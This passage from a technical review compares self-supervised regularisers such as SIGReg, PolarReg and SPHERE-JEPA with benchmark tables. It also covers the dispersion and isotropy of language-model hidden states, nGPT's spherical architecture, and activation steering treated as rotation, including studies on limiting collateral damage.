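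SPHERE-JEPA scales each embedding to length 1 and then follows the same steps as SIGReg. It compares the projections with the distribution of one coordinate of a random unit vector, whose density is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). Scaling LeJEPA's embeddings to length 1 after training would not be equivalent, because LeJEPA's loss also penalises wrong lengths, and because the usual tests use the representation before the projector.

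The table compares the two methods by linear-probe and nearest-neighbour accuracy. Galaxy10 is a set of galaxy photographs.

| Encoder and data | LeJEPA, probe | SPHERE-JEPA, probe | LeJEPA, neighbours | SPHERE-JEPA, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 59.2% | 61.0% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet-100 | 70.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 72.5% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 65.7% |
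| ResNet-50, Galaxy10 | 75.0% | 72.1% | 70.6% | 68.7% |

The sphere did at least as well with both vision transformers (ViT) and worse with both convolutional networks (ResNet). The ImageNet figures are from single runs, and the others are averages of four runs. The theory predicts an advantage for nearest neighbours in particular, but the methods tied on ImageNet. The clearest gain was in searching for other views of the same computer-generated texture, where mean average precision rose from 85.5 to 91.8.

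Nicollier and colleagues also trained the ViT-Tiny encoder with InfoNCE, and it reached only 51.9% with a probe and 56.9% with nearest neighbours. Prescribing the distribution worked much better than repelling pairs in this comparison, but a test on one small encoder is not enough to establish a general advantage.

### Why SIGReg accepts 48 dimensions out of 64

Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg can fail to detect when embeddings leave dimensions unused. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to a random 48-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, then moved the points within it to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted every batch as Gaussian, with SIGReg values lower than for any of 1,000 batches drawn from a true Gaussian. When the embeddings filled only 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90% of the batches.

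The total variance is correct if each of the 48 dimensions has a variance of 64/48, or 1.33. On average, three quarters of a random direction's squared length lies in the subspace, so the projected variance averages 0.75 × 1.33 = 1, exactly the target. Only the differences between directions reveal the problem. If the embeddings fill r of d dimensions evenly, the projected variance itself varies across random directions with a variance of

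2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)),

which is 0.010 here. But an estimate of variance from N samples also has an error, with a variance of about 2/N, or 0.008 for a batch of 256. The sign of collapse is therefore hardly larger than the sampling noise.

Using more directions changes neither number. A batch of 1,024 reduces the noise to 0.002, and the test then rejects the 48-dimensional batches. More dimensions make detection harder, since the formula gives only 0.0026 for 192 of 256 dimensions, the same fraction as before. Klindt and colleagues found a similar dependence on batch size when they used SIGReg to recover 4,096 simulated factors. A linear map recovered 66% of the variance with batches of 256 and 99.9% with batches of 1,024.

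The weakness also appears in trained encoders. After 200 epochs on small photographs, LeJEPA's 64-dimensional embeddings had a participation ratio of 40.0. The participation ratio measures effective dimensions and equals r when the variance is spread equally over r directions. It is less clear whether the lost dimensions affect accuracy. In Balestriero and LeCun's own ImageNet tests, doubling the batch from 512 to 1,024 images did not improve probe accuracy, which went from 74.7% to 74.1%.

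Making embeddings fill every dimension may also be the wrong goal. *UR-JEPA* (2026) objects that SIGReg pushes them to do this even if the data vary along fewer dimensions, and instead uses a target with a lower intrinsic dimension.

### Shorter embeddings for ambiguous images

Das and Chaudhari also argue that an encoder should not reach LeJEPA's target. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction. The alignment term works against this independence. If all views of image i have length ρᵢ, the term is proportional to

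Σᵢ ρᵢ² Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ measures how much the directions of the image's views disagree. Suppose a clear photograph has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 0.5, and the available lengths are 15 and 17. Giving the ambiguous photograph the shorter length makes the sum 141, and the opposite choice makes it 167. The set of lengths is the same in both cases, so alignment favours short embeddings for ambiguous images. These images often lie between classes, which ties length to direction.

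Das and Chaudhari's regulariser, PolarReg, prescribes the lengths and directions separately. It sorts the lengths in a batch and moves each towards the corresponding quantile of the lengths of Gaussian vectors. It also sorts the cosines between all pairs of images and moves each towards the corresponding quantile of the cosines between random directions. PolarReg thus returns to comparing pairs, but unlike ordinary repulsion, it moves some pairs closer together if too few are close.

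Pairwise cosines reveal lost dimensions that random projections miss. If 256 directions span only 48 of 64 dimensions, their mean squared cosine is at least 0.0170, by the Welch bound from the section on toy models. For 256 random directions in all 64 dimensions, it averages 0.0156, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001.

Das and Chaudhari trained encoders on ImageNet-100 with three regularisers to test whether independence helps. A higher dependence score means that length and direction are more closely related.

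| Regulariser | Linear-probe accuracy | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% | 86.8 |
| Lengths, cosines and independence | 80.0% | 18.7 |
| Lengths and cosines only | 81.0% | 114.7 |

Averaged over three runs, enforcing the Gaussian target more accurately raised accuracy by one point over SIGReg, and dropping the independence requirement added another. Dropping it also removes a penalty, which leaves one fewer term to balance during training, so the second gain may not come entirely from the looser target. A refined version of PolarReg reached 82.4% accuracy.

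On the full ImageNet, a ViT-B encoder trained for 100 epochs reached 75.5% accuracy with PolarReg and 72.1% with LeJEPA. A larger encoder trained with PolarReg for 400 epochs reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. PolarReg matched VISReg's final accuracy after 86 epochs. iBOT, an older method that uses a teacher network, did better with the smaller encoder, reaching 79.8% compared with PolarReg's 76.7% after 400 epochs.

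### What scaling to unit length discards

The length of an image's embedding can indicate how far to trust a probe's prediction. With PolarReg's ViT-B encoder, the probe classified 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images correctly, but 91.8% of the 10% with the longest embeddings. Short embeddings also helped identify images unlike the training data, such as galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. They did not reveal mild blur or changes in contrast, because the image alterations used in training make the encoder insensitive to these.

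Scaling embeddings to unit length removes some of this information. Direction preserves part of it, since embeddings far from their class mean tend to be short. But among images at the same angle from the mean, those whose views disagree more have shorter embeddings, and scaling removes that difference. SPHERE-JEPA, SimCLR and CLIP all compute their losses after scaling, so none of them directly trains the original length.

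Differences in embedding length can be informative even when they are small. If the lengths match the Gaussian target in 256 dimensions, the shortest tenth are below about 15.1 and the longest tenth are above 16.9. Scaling would raise the atom activations of a typical ambiguous image by about 12% relative to those of a very clear one. This would hardly change which concepts an SAE finds. The SAE could also fail to capture the confidence signal in unscaled embeddings, because variation in length accounts for only 0.2% of their average squared length. Recording each length before scaling preserves the signal.

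### Whether a Gaussian leaves room for sparse features

An exactly Gaussian target is incompatible with the directions that SAEs are meant to find. Suppose 1% of images contain a bicycle, and its presence adds 5 to the embedding's coordinate along a "bicycle" direction. The projections onto this direction then have a small second bump near 5. A standard normal distribution puts fewer than one value in a million beyond 5, so embeddings that match the target can't have this bump. The same holds for every direction, because all projections of the target are normal. The target is also rotationally symmetric, as uniform embeddings are, so it has no preferred axes for an SAE to find.

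SIGReg is unlikely to enforce this strictly, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the bicycle direction. In 256 dimensions, the chance that their cosine exceeds 0.5 in absolute value is about one in 10¹⁷. A million training steps with 1,024 random directions each would almost certainly never include one that close. The bicycle shifts the projection along a typical random direction by only about 0.3.

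We can make the comparison more precise with excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. If the total variance along the bicycle direction is 1 and everything except the bicycle feature is normal, the excess kurtosis is 5.8 along that direction but averages 0.0003 along random ones. If all 256 perpendicular axes had such a feature, the average would rise to 0.07. For comparison, an estimate of excess kurtosis from 256 normal samples has an error of about 0.31.

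This is only an argument, and one experiment provides some evidence against it. Balestriero and LeCun started with points from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian and rearranged two of the coordinates into an X shape, keeping the variances equal. Minimising SIGReg along just ten new random directions per step gradually removed the X, so a weak push can add up over many steps. But the points could move freely, and there was no alignment term to counteract SIGReg. Also, in a trained encoder, the target applies to the embeddings after the projector, so the representation before it, which people usually study, may keep sparse features even if the embeddings lose them.

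The theory of LeJEPA leaves the same gap. Klindt and colleagues assume that the true factors z are Gaussian and that a partner's factors equal ρz plus independent noise. Squares and higher powers of a factor then correlate less with their counterparts than the factor itself does (ρ² for the square, compared with ρ). The encoder with the best alignment therefore avoids such distortions and recovers the factors up to a rotation. They prove that, among independent factors with additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only for Gaussian ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover features that are usually absent, which are far from Gaussian.

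In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) therefore use a target that allows sparsity. They apply a ReLU to the embeddings and match them to a Gaussian whose negative values are set to zero. The Gaussian's mean controls how many coordinates are active. A mean of zero leaves half active, and a mean 1.64 standard deviations below zero leaves 5%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell sharply only when more than about 95% of the entries were zero. Like non-negative contrastive learning, this target gives the coordinate axes a special role. Kuang and colleagues emphasise accuracy, sparsity and statistical independence, which do not establish that people can name what each coordinate represents.

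### Evidence from probes

No study seems to have trained an SAE on a LeJEPA-type encoder or steered one along a feature direction, so the evidence on readability comes from probes. Klindt and colleagues tested linear probes on ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet photographs with properties such as pose and background. Probes on LeJEPA averaged 67.7% balanced accuracy over nine properties, compared with 58.9% for DINO, an older method trained on the same images, and 65.6% for DINOv2, which was trained on far more data. These encoders differ in much more than their target distribution, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

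SIGReg also prevents collapse in world models, which learn to predict how a scene changes. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that linear probes can read physical quantities, such as the position of a block, from its embeddings. In a simple navigation task, its embeddings matched or beat those of a competing model, PLDM, on every probe measure, but PLDM planned better. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) added a physical training target to a similar model, which improved the readout of most quantities over the Gaussian target alone.

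A known target distribution can also help estimate how common an input is. *LeCellModel* (2026) trains an encoder on gene activity in single cells and uses the Gaussian target to make this estimate for each cell's state. Replacing SIGReg with VICReg made the estimates worse.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tests the effect of the regulariser's strength most directly, in a model that combines vision, force and touch. Giving SIGReg less weight improved the readout of every physical quantity tested. This fits the idea that enforcing a Gaussian can hide useful structure, but the result comes from a single run, and lowering SIGReg's weight also gives prediction more influence.

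## Language models: spreading hidden states and steering by angle

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a vector called a hidden state, which every layer updates. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the last hidden state with the output vector of each token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities. Training pulls the hidden state towards the output vector of the correct token and pushes it away from the others. This resembles InfoNCE, but the vectors have no fixed length and, as in CLIP, the loss never compares two vectors of the same kind. Researchers have measured how widely hidden states spread, added losses that spread them further, and steered models by rotating them.

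### Wider spread and better predictions

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) defines dispersion as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of hidden states, usually from the last layer. The researchers compared dispersion with perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

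In one study, researchers sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by perplexity and divided them into small groups. Hidden states were more widely spread in groups of easily predicted passages than in groups of difficult ones. The pattern appeared in several model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and in encyclopedia articles, news and medical abstracts. It was absent in early layers and grew stronger in later ones.

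Li and colleagues suggest that confident predictions push hidden states into distinct regions. If a model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris" after one passage and to "seven" after another, its hidden states for the two passages must point towards different output vectors. When two passages are hard to continue, both states may point towards a similar mixture of the output vectors for common words.

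The spread also increased among similar passages. Li and colleagues collected 500 groups of 100 passages. The passages in each group all led up to the same ten-word phrase. As a Llama model trained, the distances between hidden states grew both within groups and between them.

To test whether spreading the states improves predictions, they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, with an added loss of −λ times the dispersion. One set of runs used only Wikipedia text. The other also used Python code, and in those runs the added loss pushed apart only pairs of one Wikipedia state and one code state. The table shows perplexity after 1,000 training steps, without and with the added loss.

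| Learning rate | Wikipedia only | Mixed data, Wikipedia | Mixed data, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 → 108.2 | 171.7 → 158.8 | 23.8 → 22.3 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 → 93.6 | 175.7 → 150.2 | 22.8 → 20.8 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 166.9 → 155.2 | 22.1 → 20.5 |

The gains were 1% to 3% on Wikipedia alone and 6% to 15% on the mixed data. But training was far from finished. At the lowest learning rate, the ordinary model's perplexity on Wikipedia had halved in the last 500 steps, so the added loss may only speed up early training.

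### Dispersion is not isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned three small models (BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT) on nine language tasks, with a penalty that could make the hidden states more or less isotropic. Performance tended to fall with more isotropy and rise with less. Scores were higher with the isotropy-reducing penalty than without it in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, and lower in five. Most gains were below one point, and the penalised runs had extra settings to tune, so the consistent direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

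The two studies measure different things. As the section on alignment and uniformity explained, the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean of the unit vectors. Dispersion is 1 minus this quantity, so it depends only on the mean. Isotropy concerns how the states vary around their mean. Rudman and Eickhoff measure it with a score that takes several steps to compute but simplifies to

(P − 1)/(d − 1), where P = (Σ vₖ)² / Σ vₖ².

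Here vₖ is the variance along the k-th main direction, and P is the participation ratio from the LeJEPA section, which measures the effective number of dimensions. The score is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when all the variance lies along one direction.

Dispersion and the isotropy score can disagree. States split evenly between two opposite poles have a dispersion of about 1, like a perfectly uniform distribution, but an isotropy score of 0. If the states instead form a round cloud whose centre is three times as far from the origin as the typical state is from the centre, the average cosine is about 0.9, so dispersion is about 0.1, but the isotropy score is 1.

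A single sub-layer can also change dispersion a lot. In the final block of GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues measured a dispersion of 0.83 after the attention sub-layer and 0.24 after the feed-forward sub-layer that follows it. These values correspond to mean vectors of length 0.41 and 0.87.

Rudman and Eickhoff also tested CosReg, an older penalty on the average cosine that is essentially the same as Li and colleagues' added loss for a single kind of text. CosReg shifted the mean of the states, mostly along one coordinate, but did not make them isotropic. After fine-tuning with it, the three models had isotropy scores between 0.004 and 0.007, equivalent to only about four to six effective dimensions out of the usual 768.

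CosReg lowered performance in 20 of the 27 combinations, so the results conflict on whether pushing states apart helps. The strength of the push may explain some of the conflict. Rudman and Eickhoff gave the penalty a weight of 1, while Li and colleagues used weights of 0.02 or less on their mixed data.

The number of classes probably matters too. Rudman and Eickhoff cite a mathematical argument by Mickus and colleagues that isotropy conflicts with the clustering that helps a classifier. The conflict is severe for a few clusters and slight for many (see the temperature section). Most of the nine tasks have only a handful of classes, and two classes need just one direction, whereas next-token prediction has tens of thousands of possible answers.

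Both studies measured prediction or task performance, not whether concepts became easier to extract. Rudman and Eickhoff caution that their results cover only fine-tuning. Training a model with isotropic states from the start might give different results.

### A language model on a sphere

nGPT, a language model architecture from Nvidia, does place its hidden states on a sphere. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, rescale every hidden state to length 1, along with the token embeddings and the vectors that make up the weight matrices. Predictions then depend on cosines, multiplied by a learned scale that plays the role of 1 divided by the temperature. Each attention or feed-forward block proposes a point b on the sphere, and the hidden state h moves part of the way towards it:

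h ← Norm(h + α(b − h)),

where Norm rescales a vector to length 1. In trained models, α averaged between 0.20 and 0.37.

Models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy, with the largest reductions on long texts. Each step took 60% to 80% longer in the early implementation. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the design to larger hybrid models that combine Transformer and Mamba-2 layers.

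nGPT's token embeddings lie on a hypersphere but are not spread uniformly over it. The cosines between them did not concentrate around zero, and Loshchilov and colleagues conclude that the embeddings form clusters, possibly reflecting patterns in language. Fixing the lengths of vectors restricts them to the sphere but does not spread them out, and nothing in the loss pushes two hidden states apart.

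A fixed length does not single out any axes either, but α may, because it has a separate learned value for each coordinate. nGPT's designers measured lengths, spectra and learned scales, but these measurements do not show whether single coordinates carry meaning as a result. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle* (2026) comes closer to interpretability by using an nGPT-style output block and contrastive learning on a hypersphere to study how representations of emotions are arranged.

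### Adding a vector as a rotation

nGPT's layers repeatedly add a vector to the state and restore its length. Researchers can do the same to an ordinary language model when they steer it. If the state h and the steering direction v both have length 1 and a cosine of c, the sum h + αv has length

√(1 + 2αc + α²),

and its cosine with v is (c + α) divided by that length. The sum lies in the plane that contains h and v. Restoring the length therefore leaves a state that has rotated towards v within that plane.

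| Starting angle to v | Strength α | Rotation | Length before restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 90° | 3 | 72° | 3.16 |
| 60° | 1 | 30° | 1.73 |
| 120° | 1 | 60° | 1.00 |

Tripling the strength from 1 to 3 adds only 27 degrees of rotation but more than doubles the length. For a real hidden state, the effect depends on α relative to the state's length, so the same strength affects different states differently. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a state of length 20 by 27 degrees, but one of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees.

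### Which part does the steering

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of angle and length in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on the sentiment of film reviews. For each model and dataset, they took the difference between the average hidden states of 256 positive and 256 negative examples as the steering direction, and steered at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

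They first trained three linear probes to recognise each concept: one on the original states, one on the states scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. The first two were about equally accurate, while the third did little better than guessing. This held even for Gemma, whose last prompt token's state typically varied in length by about 53%, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models. So length carried almost no useful information about these concepts, though it did about confidence in PolarReg's image embeddings.

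Length still affected how well the steered models worked. Aparin and Gaintseva chose a separate steering strength for each token so that its hidden state reached a set cosine γ with the steering direction. They then either kept the added length or rescaled the state to its original length. If a state starts perpendicular to the direction, steering multiplies its length by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at γ = 0.3 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7.

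At low γ, the two versions behaved alike. At high γ, the version that restored the original length raised perplexity much more than the other and reduced accuracy more on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Making the restored states 20% longer at γ = 0.7 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered concept changed by no more than about 2.5 points. The 20% increase was the largest tested, so the best length may be greater.

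Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. A more concrete possibility is that a longer state weakens the effect of later layers, which may respond badly to a strongly steered state. A standard layer in these models rescales the state to a fixed length, computes an update from the rescaled copy and adds that update to the original state. Lengthening the state by 20% therefore leaves the update roughly unchanged but makes it about a sixth smaller relative to the state.

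However, when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token, restoring the original length made little difference. Rotating every token by the same angle was much more harmful at high strengths, even though rotation also preserves length. This may be partly because the first token's state is exceptionally long in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a fixed vector hardly turns such a long state, but a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this explanation.

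### Side effects and evenly spread features

Rotation changes the readings of other concepts too. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the other feature directions f. If steering moves a state from h to x, both of length 1, the damage is

E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[f fᵀ].

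The goal is to find the x that has a chosen cosine γ with the steering direction v and causes the least damage. If the features are spread uniformly over the sphere, Σ is proportional to the identity matrix, and the damage is proportional to the squared distance between h and x. Plain rotation then causes the least damage because it reaches the nearest permitted point. Nguyen and colleagues prove that rotation is also best for limiting the worst possible change when the other features are perpendicular, or nearly perpendicular, to v.

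These conditions are sufficient, but not all of the evenness is necessary. A short calculation shows that rotation minimises the average damage from every starting state only if Σ gives equal weight to all directions perpendicular to v and has v as an eigenvector. The weight along v doesn't matter, because every permitted x has the same cosine with v. For a particular starting state, rotation can be optimal under weaker conditions.

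This kind of evenness doesn't require low coherence. If 768 perpendicular directions each have an exact duplicate, Σ is still proportional to the identity, but the coherence is 1. Steering along one of those directions affects its duplicate just as strongly.

Uneven features can make a different path better. Suppose "music", "sport" and "winter" are perpendicular directions, and "snow" equals 0.8 times "winter" plus 0.6 times "sport". A text about music has a state along the "music" direction, and someone steers it towards "winter" until the cosine is 0.6. If "music", "sport" and "snow" count equally as side effects, the results are:

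| Change in reading | Plain rotation | Least total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Music | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Sport | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Snow | +0.48 | +0.37 |
| Sum of squares | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The better path reduces the total by about a fifth, but it does so by moving the text away from "sport", which plain rotation does not change. The rise in "snow" may also not be damage, since a text about winter is more likely to mention snow.

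### Measuring side effects from hidden states

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of h hᵀ over the hidden states of ordinary text. Their method, COAST, starts from the rotated state and adjusts it step by step to reduce the estimated damage. An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva supports giving extra weight to directions in which the states vary strongly. They kept a steered state's length and its cosine with the steering direction fixed, and changed the rest of it. Perplexity rose most for changes along high-variance directions and least for changes along random ones.

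This substitution is the most direct link between uniformity and steering. If repulsion between inputs during training spread the hidden states uniformly over a sphere, the average of h hᵀ would be proportional to the identity, and plain rotation, the simplest way of steering, would cause the least damage by COAST's measure.

However, this measure describes only the inputs, so it doesn't show whether steering towards one concept also moves an input towards another. The ten cat and dog photographs in the first section have an average squared coordinate of 0.328 along the vertical axis and 0.336 along each of the other two. They are almost perfectly even by this measure, so plain rotation is nearly optimal for them, but steering one of them towards "indoors" still moves it towards "cat".

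In practice, COAST's correction made little difference to general ability. On six benchmarks of 100 ordinary questions each, the average accuracies of steered models were:

| Model | Plain rotation | COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The largest difference corresponds to about two questions out of 600. Nguyen and colleagues also report that estimated damage predicts accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on Qwen2.5 14B. But they got these correlations by varying the steering method and strength, and stronger steering would increase estimated damage and lower accuracy even if the weighting were uninformative.

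Leaving some inputs unsteered is another way to limit side effects. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that moves each state over the sphere towards nearby examples of the desired behaviour and away from nearby examples of the undesired behaviour. It then restores the state's original length. Lengths varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% in the four models tested. If a prompt is too unlike the examples, the method weakens the steering or switches it off. It did better than earlier methods in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity reduction, and it largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks.

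### When a side effect is correct

For human values, some changes along other directions are expected. Schwartz's psychological theory places compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, close together on a circle and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) extracted steering directions for 20 values and compared the cosines between them with those the theory predicts. Neighbouring values should be 18 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.95.

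In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, the rank correlation between measured and predicted cosines was 0.46 for ordinary addition, 0.40 for spherical steering and 0.51 for a method based on sparse autoencoders, compared with 0.22 for the model's unsteered states. Spherical steering therefore recovered the circle no better than addition did. All these correlations were lower after the model was trained to follow instructions.

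Methods that recovered the circle better also steered more predictably. Steering towards one value strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones. Nguyen and colleagues' formula would count both changes as damage, and a penalty that forced the 20 directions apart would erase the circle.

The steering experiments in this section all used models trained without a uniformity loss, so they do not show whether spreading hidden states during training would make steering more precise. A controlled test would be to train the same language model with and without a uniformity loss, then compare the side effects of rotating their hidden states by the same angle. nGPT could be a third case, since its hidden states have a fixed length but no loss spreads them out.
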